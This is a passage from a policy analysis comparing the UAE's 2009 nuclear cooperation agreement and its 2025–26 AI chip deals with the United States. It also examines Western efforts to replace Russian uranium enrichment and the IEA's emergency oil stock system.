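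Volpe argues that the alternatives to inducements are weak. Denying technology works less well as the American nuclear industry shrinks and customers turn to France, Russia or China. Sanctions on allies damage relationships that Washington values for other reasons. Volpe thinks an inducement can succeed if it comes before a country has built plants, trained staff and created institutions that will fight to keep them. In 2017 Volpe considered this approach promising for Saudi Arabia and Jordan but unlikely to work for Japan or South Korea, whose programmes were already mature.

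In the terms of the inequality, a package worth V a year that a country loses if it enriches changes the condition to

C + V < F + B.

If C is $100 million, F is $10 million and B is $120 million, a country would enrich despite a fuel guarantee unless it were offered a package worth more than $30 million a year. The United States cannot observe B, so a government that wants a larger package has an incentive to exaggerate its interest in enrichment, or to start a programme in order to trade it away. Volpe calls this problem moral hazard. Non-aligned countries would also resist a legally binding pledge, so Volpe wants negotiators to be free to seek the strictest limits each country will accept.

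South Korea has behaved as Volpe predicted. Saudi Arabia is a harder case for the theory, because it refused to renounce enrichment even at the earliest possible stage. A different package might still have worked. In the 2026 agreement, the United States used part of its leverage to secure a favoured place for its companies and dropped its demand that Saudi Arabia renounce enrichment. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Saudi Nuclear Deal Would Set a Dangerous New Proliferation Precedent* warns that the result may support a Saudi hedging strategy.

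Brookings' *A way forward on a US-Saudi civil nuclear agreement* suggests a different exchange, in which the United States would help Saudi Arabia with its reactors and Saudi Arabia would invest in an enrichment plant in the United States. The kingdom would gain a place in the industry and some income, and the United States would rely less on Russia. But the plant would be on American soil, and the Saudis know that Iran never received enriched uranium from Eurodif, the enrichment venture in France in which it held a share.

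## The United Arab Emirates: access in return for limits

In 2009 the United Arab Emirates (UAE) promised not to enrich uranium on its own soil and gained American nuclear cooperation in return. Saudi Arabia has since refused to make the same promise. In 2025 the UAE struck another deal with Washington, for AI chips and data centres. In both deals, the supplier state opens its exports to the buyer, and the buyer accepts limits on what it builds, whom it deals with or how it uses the goods. Countries that buy from the IAEA's fuel bank must accept inspections, but not limits of this kind.

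### The ban on enrichment

The UAE decided against enrichment before its nuclear agreement with the United States made that decision binding. In a March 2008 white paper, the government chose long-term foreign fuel supply over enrichment and reprocessing at home. US Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice signed a first version of the agreement in January 2009. The two governments then reopened the text, mainly to turn the Emirati policy into an explicit prohibition, and signed the revised version in May. The agreement took effect on 17 December 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates Nuclear Program and Proposed U.S. Nuclear Cooperation*.

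Article 7 of the *Agreement for Cooperation Between the Government of the United States* (U.S. Congress, 2009) forbids the UAE from having plants for enrichment, reprocessing, heavy water or plutonium fuel on its territory. No American partner had accepted such a ban in an agreement of this type before, and US officials came to call it the "gold standard". The ban applies only inside the UAE, so the country could apparently still buy a share in an enrichment plant abroad.

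The agreement runs for 30 years, but the ban in Article 7 continues for as long as material, equipment or components supplied under the agreement remain in the country, unless both governments agree that these are no longer usable. American parts in a reactor designed to run for 60 years could therefore keep the ban in force into the 2080s.

If the UAE broke the ban, the United States could stop cooperating, demand the return, at fair market value, of what it had supplied, and end the agreement on 90 days' notice. It would first have to consider whether the breach was deliberate. If it was not, the United States should try to give the UAE time to correct it.

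### Korean reactors and fuel from six suppliers

In return, the UAE mostly became eligible for American nuclear exports. American companies cannot get export licences for major nuclear goods without an agreement of this kind, but the agreement itself does not supply reactors or fuel. On fuel supply, the United States promised only to "endeavor" to take necessary and feasible steps. Two less prominent clauses may be worth more to the UAE. When the governments decide how much fuel the country may hold, they must take into account that it cannot enrich its own, which supports allowing a larger stock. The United States also promised not to use its consent rights for commercial gain.

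Ten days after the agreement took effect, the UAE chose a South Korean consortium to build four reactors at Barakah, on the Gulf coast, for about $20 billion. The American agreement still mattered because the Korean design contains US technology. The first reactor entered commercial service in 2021 and the fourth in 2024. Together the four have a capacity of 5.6 gigawatts and supply about a quarter of the country's electricity.

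In 2012 the state nuclear company signed six fuel contracts, worth about $3 billion, with suppliers from the United States, Canada, Britain, France and Russia. A South Korean company makes the finished fuel assemblies. The UAE thus has several sellers for the early steps of fuel production but depends heavily on one country for fabrication.

The IAEA's fuel bank cannot explain the Emirati decision, because the agency's Board did not approve the bank until a year after the US-UAE agreement took effect. The UAE wanted reactors quickly and could buy fuel from several countries. It also wanted to be trusted, and the UAE Embassy's *President Obama Advances US-UAE Bilateral Nuclear Energy Agreement* presents the promise as breaking "the link to future militarization". The UAE is therefore weak evidence that access persuades states to give up enrichment, but better evidence that access can keep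 a state from reversing that choice once it has willingly made it. A later Emirati government that wanted to enrich would have to risk its American supplies.

### Equal terms with the neighbours

The UAE also protected itself in case other states in the region later got better terms. In a minute attached to the agreement, the United States confirmed that Emirati terms would be no less favourable than those of any other Middle Eastern state without nuclear weapons. If one of those states gets a better deal, the UAE can ask for the details and for consultations on amending its own agreement to restore equality. The clause follows one in the 1981 US agreement with Egypt.

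Washington's promise of equal terms does not release the UAE from Article 7. Both governments must consent to any amendment, and the agreement does not provide for binding arbitration. The United States also has to share details only as far as its agreements with the neighbour allow, so the confidential side letters to the 2026 Saudi deal could stay confidential. Even so, once Saudi Arabia has an agreement with a path to enrichment, the UAE can ask for the same path, and a refusal would be hard to reconcile with the promise.

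Few countries followed the Emirati example. The Arms Control Association reported in 2008 that Bahrain and Saudi Arabia had made preliminary pledges not to pursue sensitive nuclear technology. The Saudi pledge did not lead to a binding agreement. Taiwan accepted a ban in its 2014 agreement, while Vietnam gave only a statement of intent that year. Jordan, which has uranium ore, refused a ban. Besides the objections of principle that sank the earlier proposals, states had a practical reason to refuse the American condition, since they could still buy reactors from Russia or China. The UAE, by contrast, had no uranium industry to protect and gave up little that it wanted.

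### Promised chips and licensed chips

On 15 May 2025, during a visit by President Trump, the two governments announced a campus of AI data centres in Abu Dhabi with a capacity of 5 gigawatts, nearly as much as Barakah's. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the Emirati AI company G42 would build the campus and run it with American partners. The governments reserved the campus's compute for the big US cloud companies and other approved providers, who could use it to serve the nearly half of the world's population living within 3,200 kilometres.

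*U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes a preliminary agreement that reportedly allowed up to 500,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips a year. About 100,000 would go to G42's systems and 400,000 to American firms operating in the UAE. At Stargate UAE, the campus's first cluster, G42 owns and pays for the site, while OpenAI, Oracle and other US companies are expected to run the models and cloud services.

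Export licences came much more slowly. In November 2025 the US government let G42 buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips, subject to security and reporting conditions, according to U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) puts the need at roughly 500,000 chips per gigawatt. The licensed chips would therefore fill

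35,000 ÷ 500,000 = 0.07 gigawatts,

or 1.4% of the planned campus. They amounted to about a third of what G42 was reportedly to receive each year.

On 10 July 2026, ten days after it lifted the controls on Fable 5, the Commerce Department began letting a list of approved buyers get AI chips without individual licences. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists certain US companies and their subsidiaries, two Emirati AI companies, and Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* identifies the two AI companies as G42 and Core42. Other Emirati companies, including state-owned ones, still need licences, though the department intends to look favourably on applications involving the state-backed investment company MGX.

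G42 and Core42 have this status only until 6 April 2027. After that they must reapply unless they have "become U.S. companies". Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) points out that the rule does not define this phrase. If incorporating in the United States is enough, the UAE gives up little. If the phrase means American ownership, the UAE would have to hand over control of its leading AI company to keep buying chips freely.

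### Building during the Gulf war

In March 2026, weeks after the war began in February, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon Web Services sites in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and the company's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). In April, Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a potential target and published a map of its supposed location. The site is near Al Dhafra, an air base that hosts US troops and has also been attacked.

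No damage to Stargate UAE itself has been reported, but the war has changed the plan. Four of Reuters' sources expected a network of data centres across the country to replace the single campus. Officials were considering air defences, underground halls and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. Construction of the first gigawatt, a $30 billion project, was to continue with some added protection. G42 maintained that work was progressing as planned.

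The first 200 megawatts were due in 2026. As late as 17 November, IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power Than the Country* (2026), a newswire release, still described them as "supposed to be live this year". They would make up 4% of the campus's 5 gigawatts and, by the Middle East Institute's ratio, power about 100,000 chips. The remaining capacity will strain the grid. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, estimates that the full campus could use power equal to a quarter of current Emirati demand, which is roughly what the four reactors at Barakah supply.

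The attacks show that countries hoping to rent compute in the Gulf face a danger that export law does not cover. Spreading work over several data centres protects a customer against a fire in one of them, but missiles damaged three in two countries within a month. Spreading work across sites within the UAE will help against a single strike, but much less in a long war.

### The two bargains compared

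| Term | Nuclear agreement of 2009 | AI deals since 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What the UAE gives up | Enrichment, reprocessing and related plants on its soil | AI ties with China, and free choice of who uses the compute |
| What it receives | Legal access to US nuclear exports; a promise of effort on fuel | AI chips, and US cloud services on its soil |
| What else it offers | Nothing beyond the price of the goods | Investment in US data centres |
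| Who verifies | The IAEA, with US inspectors in reserve | The US Commerce Department and the companies |
| How fast the supplier can stop | Termination takes 90 days; fuel already delivered remains usable | New chips: at once. Live access: within hours. Installed chips keep running |
| How long restraint lasts | At least 30 years, probably longer | No published term; G42's chip access comes up for review in April 2027 |

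The nuclear agreement has the stronger inspection system. The IAEA monitors all nuclear activity in the UAE, and Washington would not license exports until the country had accepted the Additional Protocol, which widens the inspectors' powers. If the IAEA stopped inspecting, American inspectors could take over. No international body checks AI chips, so the supplier judges for itself whether the buyer has complied. The Commerce Department has an export control officer in the UAE and monitors G42's compliance. Chavez expected licences to require logs, audits and US inspection rights.

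The agreement behind Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42 in 2024 is a partial exception. Chavez reports that a joint committee of the two companies is meant to review compliance every quarter, and that a breach can lead to financial penalties and arbitration in London. The companies therefore have an outside arbitrator, which neither government has under the 2009 agreement. But the Microsoft agreement appears to cover only systems that Microsoft operates, and as of October 2025 Chavez had found no equivalent for Stargate UAE.

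The two bargains differ even more in how quickly a cutoff would take effect. A reactor runs for a year or more between refuellings, and the UAE buys its uranium from several countries, so it would have time to find a substitute if the United States refused to supply it. The July chip rule took effect on the day the department released it, because US law exempts export-control rules from the usual notice and comment period, and the department could withdraw it just as fast. A place on the approved list also does not override controls on particular users and uses, which include the military-intelligence provision Lutnick cited in June. When his order led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, users in the UAE got no exemption, despite the country's partnership with Washington.

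### No promise to stop training models

Like the nuclear agreement, the AI deals give the UAE American technology in return for accepting American security conditions. Article 7 of the nuclear agreement also bans enrichment. The equivalent for AI would be a promise not to train advanced models in the UAE, or not to train models above a certain size. The published terms of the deals contain no such promise, but the security conditions are not public, so a private limit is possible. In any case, Emirati institutions have long trained their own models, such as the open-weight Falcon series from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute.

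Reuters reports that the UAE agreed to cut AI ties with China and to invest in American data centres built under Stargate, a venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. The UAE also committed to preventing the diversion of chips and to checking the identity of customers who use the compute. G42 had already removed Huawei equipment and sold its stakes in Chinese technology companies, steps that Chavez counts as voluntary. The UAE's promises restrict whom it works with but leave it free to develop its own AI.

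A cap on chips could have restrained training indirectly. Under a rule that the Biden administration proposed and the Trump administration rescinded, a foreign company with strong security could have bought computing power equal to 320,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips by 2027. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries*, reckon that this would have kept such a company about a year behind the leaders. They warn that more than about 400,000 H100-equivalents within two years would put an Emirati or Saudi company on the way to data centres of the leading size. If a Blackwell chip does the work of 2.5 H100s, as they estimate for a close relative of the model G42 is buying, G42's reported share would amount to

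100,000 × 2.5 × 2 years = 500,000 H100-equivalents,

which is over their line. The July rule's explanatory text mentions no ceiling, and four days later a Commerce Department official told Congress that the administration no longer intended to replace the Biden rule.

The two bargains therefore have opposite effects on whether the UAE develops its own industry. The nuclear agreement ruled out a domestic fuel industry and left the UAE to buy fuel abroad. The AI deals help the country build capacity at home, on condition that most of the equipment and many of the operators are American. The UAE still depends on imported chips, but nothing in these deals discourages countries from building their own AI industries.

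### Whether other countries could get the same deal

The Middle East Institute presents the chip approvals as a model for the other Gulf states, East Africa and South Asia. Once Washington has a legal procedure and a security standard, it can apply both to the next country, and a state that builds on American chips is less likely to turn to Chinese ones. Morgan Lewis also expects the July rule to serve as a template for other partners. Chavez is more cautious, saying the Gulf deals could become prototypes if Washington adds formal oversight but might otherwise be American in name only.

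The AI deals may also spread more easily because they require less. The gold standard failed to spread partly because it required a lasting ban, whereas many governments might agree to exclude Huawei and check their customers.

Other countries can use the arrangement as a model, however, only if they can read its terms. The 2009 agreement is public, and Congress had 90 days to review it. The security conditions for G42's chips were still unpublished in January 2026, and the Middle East Institute itself urged the government to release them. Until it does, another country cannot tell what it would have to do to qualify.

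The main American objection is the loss of leverage. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy note that AI chips need replacing after three to five years, and they see the threat to refuse future licences as Washington's strongest tool. The July rule keeps that power, but officials who could once stop a shipment by leaving an application unanswered must now take a public step against a military partner. Emirati money makes that step harder. In November 2026, OpenAI signed a series of agreements in Abu Dhabi while Gulf funds were reportedly discussing a part in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). An American developer that depends on Gulf investors has good reason to lobby against a cutoff. The rule and the investment both make a cutoff harder, which weakens American leverage but gives the UAE some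 assurance of supply, perhaps more than any written term of the deals does.

Leicht writes that, in a best case, the UAE might host 5–10% of the world's compute and become an "AI oil state", able to restrict supply or, in a grave US–China crisis, to change sides and take its chips with it. That case assumed about 2 million H100-equivalents through 2026. The 35,000 chips that G42 was allowed to buy in November 2025 equal about 88,000 H100-equivalents, or 4% of that total. American firms would also operate most of the planned capacity, and Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy doubt that a state could easily seize and combine data centres belonging to several companies. The danger looks remote at the present scale, but it would grow if the full campus were built.

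Much of what the UAE offered had little to do with AI. The Commerce Department justified the July rule partly by citing the country's role in the American campaign against Iran, and The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* describes the chip access as a reward for that help. Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the rule and called for Lutnick to testify about its security risks. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) notes that MGX had used a digital currency linked to the Trump family for a $2 billion investment. The evidence does not establish that this influenced the rule, but a later administration could easily attack a concession that is under such suspicion. Most governments in East Africa or South Asia don't have comparable wealth or military value to offer, so they should expect fewer chips or stricter terms.

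## Replacing Russian uranium enrichment after 2022

American and European utilities depended heavily on Russia for enrichment when it launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, whereas the UAE had spread its uranium contracts over several countries. In 2025 the utilities still bought about a quarter of their enrichment from Russia.

Switching time is how long a buyer needs to replace a supplier. The buyer avoids a shortage if its stocks last longer than that. They last for

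cover time = usable stock ÷ (yearly use − yearly supply from everyone else).

Suppose a utility uses 20 tonnes of enriched uranium a year, gets 5 of them from Russia and holds 10 tonnes in stock. If Russian deliveries stop, the stock will cover the shortfall for two years. If the replacement has to come from a plant that takes four years to build, the utility will then be short for two years, unless it ordered two years before the cutoff. A customer with live access to an AI model has no stock to draw on, so any delay in switching to another model interrupts its service.

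### Separative work

A utility usually delivers its own natural uranium to an enrichment company and pays for the effort of separating the isotopes. The trade measures that effort in separative work units (SWU). The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Uranium Marketing Annual Report* (2026) gives the formula for turning a mass F of feed into a mass P of product and a mass W of waste:

SWU = W·V(x_w) + P·V(x_p) − F·V(x_f), where V(x) = (1 − 2x) ln((1 − x)/x).

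Each x is the share of uranium-235 in that material. V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and grows as the material approaches purity in either one, so the formula measures how much the plant has separated them.

In 2025 EU utilities ordered uranium with an average of 4.05% uranium-235, and the enrichers left 0.20% in the waste, according to the Euratom Supply Agency's *Market observatory*. Those figures imply that each kilogram of enriched uranium takes 7.5 kilograms of natural uranium and 6.7 SWU. Leaving 0.30% in the waste instead would take 9.1 kilograms of natural uranium but only 5.4 SWU. A buyer short of enrichment can therefore use extra natural uranium to replace about a fifth of the enrichment it needs, which is close to the share Russia supplies. However, the buyer must find 21% more natural uranium, and Russia also provided 16% of the EU's supply of that in 2025.

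### Why Western capacity shrank

The Soviet Union built enormous enrichment capacity, partly for weapons, and after the Cold War Russia could run its centrifuges cheaply for foreign customers. Under a 1993 agreement, it also diluted 500 tonnes of weapons uranium into fuel for American reactors, finishing in 2013. Western companies still had older plants that used far more electricity than centrifuges. The last of these in the United States, at Paducah in Kentucky, also closed in 2013.

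An existing plant can keep selling at any price above its running costs, but a company builds a new one only if it expects decades of prices high enough to repay the construction. Cheap Russian supply was enough to stop Western companies from replacing aging plants. According to S&P Global's *EU enriched uranium imports from Russia rise* (2026), Stanislav Mitrakhovich, an expert at the Russian government's Financial University, argues that Europe trapped itself by cutting its own capacity and relying on cheaper Russian enrichment. Russian state media have an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the economic mechanism is sound.

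### Russia's share since 2021

Reuters' *Russia restricts enriched uranium exports to the United States* (2024) puts Russia's share of world enrichment capacity at about 44%, slightly above the estimate GAO cites. S&P Global puts Russia's capacity at more than 27 million SWU a year. Figures from the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *2025 Uranium Marketing Annual Report* (2026) show that American utilities reduced their Russian purchases unevenly.

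| Year | Bought from Russia, million SWU | Share of US purchases | Average price per SWU, all suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 3.95 | 28% | $99.54 |
| 2022 | 3.41 | 24% | $101.03 |
| 2023 | 4.14 | 27% | $106.97 |
| 2024 | 3.04 | 20% | $97.66 |
| 2025 | 3.28 | 26% | $108.70 |

The rise in 2023 came from buyers stocking up in case of sanctions. The rebound in 2025 was larger as a share than as a quantity because total purchases fell by 16%. Even so, Russia's share was well above the 17% of a decade earlier, a Bloomberg figure reproduced in nuclear-news' *Kremlin Still Key for US Atomic Power Despite Looming Import Ban* (2026).

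Average prices rose by only 9% in four years, less than general inflation. American utilities bought all their SWU in 2025 under long-term contracts, many of which carry older prices. The price for immediate delivery, a better guide to what a utility without a contract would have paid, roughly tripled between early 2022 and late 2024. The spot price European utilities paid for natural uranium also rose, from €86 a kilogram in late 2021 to about €169 in 2025.

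### An American ban and a Russian one

President Joe Biden signed the Prohibiting Russian Uranium Imports Act on 13 May 2024. It banned imports of Russian low-enriched uranium from 11 August but allowed waivers until 1 January 2028. According to the Department of Energy's *Instructions for Requesting a Waiver From the Secretary of Energy* (2024), a buyer can obtain a waiver if it has no viable alternative or if the import is in the national interest. The law in effect gave utilities just over three and a half years from the signing to switch suppliers.

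The US act banning Russian uranium imports did not require reactor operators to start replacing them early. It caps imports under waivers at 476.5 tonnes in 2024, falling to 459.1 tonnes in 2027, the same limits a trade agreement had already set for those years. The 2025 cap was nearly a quarter of what American reactors use annually. However, the Department of Energy asks waiver applicants for more evidence when their refuelling is further off, because they have more time to find another seller.

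The department also presumes that an import is in the national interest if a critical American nuclear company needs it to stay viable. This presumption helps Centrus, which resells Russian uranium while building a plant meant to replace it. S&P Global (2024) reported that Centrus obtained a waiver for 2024 and 2025 but that the department put off a decision on 2026 and 2027. *Graham Russia Sanctions Bill*, a 2026 analysis by the consultancy Capstone, describes Centrus as still receiving waivers.

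Russia retaliated on 15 November 2024 by restricting exports of enriched uranium to the United States, with exceptions for one-off licences, according to World Nuclear News' *Russia places 'tit-for-tat' ban on US uranium exports*. The government cancelled the general export licence of Tenex, the state company that sells the uranium, so every shipment to Centrus now needed separate approval, according to a Centrus announcement reported in Reuters' *Centrus says Russia canceled TENEX's licence to export low-enriched uranium to US* (2024). Russia later extended the restriction to 31 December 2027 (Global Trade Alert's *Russia*), the day before the last American waivers end.

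Deliveries continued anyway because both governments kept issuing one-off permits, according to *Russia continues to export uranium to the United States* (2025) by OSW, a Polish research institute. OSW argues that Russia has refrained from using uranium as a political weapon since 2022 because Rosatom needs a reputation for reliability to win contracts for new reactors abroad. This fits the behaviour of Tenex, which in 2024 gave American customers 60 days to get waivers but said it meant to honour its contracts, according to World Nuclear News' *DOE unveils process for Russian LEU import waivers*.

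OSW also found signs that trade was being rerouted through China. Russia sold much more enriched uranium to China, and Chinese sales to the United States jumped in 2023 and 2024 after being zero from 2020 to 2022. China may have been using Russian uranium at home and exporting its own. The American act treats uranium swapped to evade the ban as Russian, and the Biden administration opened an investigation.

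It is uncertain whether the 2028 deadline will hold. The July 2026 text of the U.S. Senate's *Lindsey O. Graham Sanctioning Russia Act of 2026* (2026) directed the president to enforce the uranium ban but exempted imports allowed under waivers, and it delayed sanctions on Rosatom's leaders until the waivers expire. President Trump signed a Russia sanctions law in September and waived key parts of it in October, including tariffs on Russian goods and penalties for buying Russian oil and gas (Singh and Ward, 2026, *Trump waives key Russia-related sanctions, tariffs before they take effect*). The 2024 act sets the uranium deadline, but a company deciding whether to build an enrichment plant has to consider that Washington might relax that too. If cheap Russian supply returned, the new plant could lose money for decades.

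### What is running in late 2026

| Project | Added capacity, SWU a year | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Urenco, New Mexico: existing building | 0.7 million | Six of eight groups of centrifuges running; the last due in spring 2027 |
| Urenco, New Mexico: new plant | 2.1 million | Construction due to start in 2029, first output in 2032, completion in 2036 |
| Centrus, Ohio | Not announced as a single figure | First new centrifuge shipped; first output due in 2029 |
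| Orano, southern France | 2.5 million | Under construction; first output due in 2028 |

Urenco's New Mexico plant is the only commercial enrichment plant in the United States. By October 2026 its expansion was three-quarters complete, according to World Nuclear News' *Milestone for Urenco USA expansion project* (2026). The capacity added so far is about 525,000 SWU a year, equal to 16% of what American utilities bought from Russia in 2025. The company says the work is ahead of schedule.

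Most of the public money has gone to plants that do not yet exist. Firstpost reported in early 2026 that the Department of Energy had awarded $2.7 billion for domestic enrichment. World Nuclear News' *Centrus ships first centrifuge for Piketon plant expansion* (2026) reports that Centrus announced a $900 million order from the department in June and is putting $560 million into its centrifuge factory in Tennessee. Much of this money supports production of uranium enriched to between 5% and 20%, which many advanced reactor designs need. Centrus also plans to sell ordinary reactor fuel, but money spent on the higher grade does little to replace Russian deliveries to existing reactors.

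If the waivers end on schedule, American utilities will lose about 3.3 million SWU a year from the start of 2028, against a gain of 0.7 million from Urenco's existing building. Centrus's new machines will start at least a year later, and Urenco's new plant four years later. European plants and existing stocks will have to fill the gap. At the end of 2025 American utilities owned 2.9 times as much uranium as they had loaded into reactors that year, but this ratio overstates how long their stocks would last, because some of the uranium still has to be enriched.

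### Europe's stockpiling

The EU has discussed a ban on Russian enriched uranium but has not imposed one. Russia's share of enrichment deliveries to EU utilities was roughly 30% before the invasion, 23.6% in 2024 and 22.6% in 2025. The quantity still rose in 2025, from 2.45 million to 2.74 million SWU, because utilities took 17% more enrichment overall while building up stocks.

Enrichers inside the EU raised their share from 64% to 73% in the same year, mostly by displacing non-EU suppliers other than Russia. Those suppliers' share fell by eight percentage points, while Russia's fell by one.

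EU utilities depend less on Russian enrichment than the shares suggest. The fuel they loaded in 2025 took 9.1 million SWU to enrich, and non-Russian suppliers alone delivered 9.4 million. As a group, the utilities could have run their reactors that year without Russian enrichment if they had stopped adding to stocks. Some individual utilities could not have, because a surplus in France does not help a reactor whose only contracted fuel comes from Russia. On average, EU utilities hold enough uranium for more than three reloads, and every utility has enough for at least one.

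EU imports of Russian enriched uranium rose to €163.5 million in January–April 2026, from €20.7 million a year earlier, which seemed to reverse the trend. Russian state media took the increase as proof of failure. Tim Yeo, who chairs the pro-nuclear New Nuclear Watch Institute, told S&P Global that shipments are large and infrequent, so one delivery can distort a comparison of a few months. French imports in April account for nearly half the total, which supports his explanation.

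### Ukraine changes its fuel supplier

For countries with Soviet-designed reactors, known as VVERs, Russian fuel fabrication was harder to replace than enrichment. They needed another factory that could make assemblies to fit the reactor, and a regulator had to agree that the new fuel was safe. Ukraine, whose 15 reactors are all VVERs, had started this work long before the invasion.

In 2000 Ukraine and the United States began a project to qualify the American company Westinghouse as a second fuel supplier. The South Ukraine power station loaded six test assemblies in 2005, and Ukraine signed a contract for regular deliveries in 2008. In 2012 operators found damage to some of the assemblies, and Ukraine stopped loading more. Westinghouse strengthened the design, and loading resumed in 2015. By then, Russia's annexation of Crimea had made the need for a second supplier much more urgent. In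 2018 a reactor at South Ukraine became the first in the country to run entirely on Westinghouse fuel.

Ukraine could stop buying Russian fuel when the full-scale invasion began because several of its reactors already used fuel from Westinghouse, which makes the assemblies in Sweden. In June 2022, Ukraine agreed to buy Westinghouse fuel for all its reactors. The two smaller reactors, at Rivne, needed a different assembly, which Ukraine had ordered in 2020 and first loaded in September 2023.

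Switching the larger reactors took about 18 years from the start of the project to a full core, though Ukraine was in no hurry for much of that time. The smaller type took three years, which is a better guide to an urgent programme, although Westinghouse had made similar fuel for Finland in the 2000s. An ordinary stock of fuel would not have lasted even three years after a sudden cutoff. Paying for a second supplier in advance helped Ukraine far more than its 10% share in Russia's Angarsk enrichment centre did.

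Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Finland, Hungary and Slovakia also run VVERs. The Euratom Supply Agency still calls their reliance on a single fuel design and supplier a significant vulnerability, although some have signed contracts with alternative suppliers. Most other EU utilities can choose between at least two fuel factories.

### Why the fuel reserves did not help

Most Western buyers did not meet the conditions for a release from a fuel bank, because Russia was still willing to sell to them. The IAEA's bank requires that a buyer have run out of sellers, and a utility that would rather not buy from Rosatom can still do so. The Angarsk reserve belongs to Russia, so it was no use to a buyer trying to stop relying on Russian supply. American utilities could get a waiver for Russian imports without first trying the American reserve.

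The reserves were also far too small. The American reserve's 230 tonnes could replace Russian imports at the 2025 cap for about six months, and the IAEA's 90 tonnes for ten weeks. The caps for 2024 to 2027 add up to 1,870 tonnes, eight times the American reserve. A reserve that large would have been expensive, and selling it off over four years could have depressed the prices that new enrichment plants depend on.

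### Home production or trusted suppliers

Advocates of domestic production can point to how long the United States has taken to end its reliance on Russian enrichment. It let its own plants close because foreign enrichment was cheaper. When it banned Russian enriched uranium, it had to postpone full enforcement until 2028, and it is now spending billions of dollars to rebuild its enrichment capacity. The EU, which kept plants in France, Germany and the Netherlands, already gets nearly three-quarters of its enrichment from within its borders.

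Much of the enrichment that replaced Russian supplies in the American market came from other foreign suppliers. Between 2023 and 2024 American utilities cut their Russian purchases by 1.1 million SWU. Their purchases of enrichment done in the United States also fell, by 1.4 million, while purchases from Britain, France, Germany and the Netherlands rose by 2.3 million. In 2025 Britain, France and the Netherlands together supplied 40% of American purchases, compared with 23% from the United States.

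Even the American share came from a plant owned by a foreign company, Urenco. The British and Dutch governments each own a third of Urenco, and two German utilities own the rest, according to World Nuclear News' *Urenco expansion plans to fuel nuclear growth* (2026). Ukraine, which has no commercial enrichment plant, went further than the United States or the EU in leaving Russian fuel.

The argument for relying on foreign suppliers assumes that some countries have kept enrichment capacity. Britain, France, Germany and the Netherlands could sell more to the United States because they already had plants when Russia invaded Ukraine, so an importer that relies on them depends on their having paid for those plants. The evidence therefore supports keeping substantial capacity outside Russia, but not necessarily building a plant in every importing country. Urenco's planned 2.1 million SWU would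 supply about 14 average American reactors. A country with two reactors could not use a plant of that size, and a much smaller one would probably produce at a higher cost.

Such a country can still help pay for capacity abroad by signing a long-term contract. Urenco had orders worth €21.3 billion at the end of 2025, up from €18.7 billion a year earlier, even though a weaker dollar reduced the euro value of its dollar contracts. Some of those orders run into the 2040s, which gives the company a reason to build and its customers a claim on the output before the next crisis.

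## Emergency oil stocks and collective release

No country is known to have drawn on the uranium reserves. Members of the International Energy Agency (IEA), a group of mostly oil-importing countries separate from the IAEA, have jointly released emergency oil six times. The agency calls each joint release a collective action. The latest and largest came in March 2026, after war nearly stopped tanker traffic through the Strait of Hormuz. The IEA owns no oil. Each government keeps a stock or makes companies keep one, and the members decide together when to release it.

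The system grew out of the embargo of 1973–74. Arab producers cut their output and stopped shipments to the United States, the Netherlands and a few other countries because those countries supported Israel. The oil price roughly quadrupled within months, and importers bid against one another for the remaining cargoes. In November 1974 a group of importers signed the *Agreement on an International Energy Program* (2018), cited here in its latest amended version. According to a note in the first printing of the *Agreement on an International Energy Program* (1975), France and Norway attended the Washington conference that led to the treaty but did not sign it. Both now take part in collective releases.

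### Ninety days of net imports

The treaty first required each member to hold enough oil to get through 60 days without net imports. The IEA's collected documents date the decision to raise this to 90 days to November 1976. The rule is

required stock = 90 × average daily net imports in the previous calendar year.

Suppose a country uses 600,000 barrels of oil a day and produces 100,000. Its net imports are 500,000 barrels a day, so it must hold 90 days' worth, or 45 million barrels. The IEA also disregards a tenth of any stock, because pumps cannot reach all the oil in a tank, which raises the requirement to 50 million. At $80 a barrel the oil costs $4 billion, and at 4% interest the country pays $160 million a year to finance it. That is about 88 cents for every barrel it imports, before storage costs.

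The 45 million usable barrels would replace all imports for 90 days, or a fifth of imports for 450 days if the country had the right mix of crude and fuels.

The total excludes some oil, including oil in pipelines, tankers at sea and military depots. The treaty lets members meet part of their duty with reserve capacity instead of stored oil, through wells they can open in an emergency or plants that can switch to another fuel. Under the formula, a net exporter does not have to hold any stocks.

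### Who holds the oil

The United States keeps its emergency oil in the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, which OpenAI cited as a precedent for "strategic compute". Congress created the reserve in 1975, and the government began filling salt caverns in Texas and Louisiana two years later. By the end of 2009 it held more than 700 million barrels. Energy Factbook's *U.S. Strategic Petroleum Reserve* (2026) notes that early emergency releases were small, at about 17 million barrels in the 1991 Gulf War and 11 million after Hurricane Katrina.

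In Germany, a public agency financed by compulsory contributions from oil companies buys and stores oil. Britain and Italy instead require companies to keep minimum stocks of their own. Japan has a government reserve and also requires industry to hold stocks.

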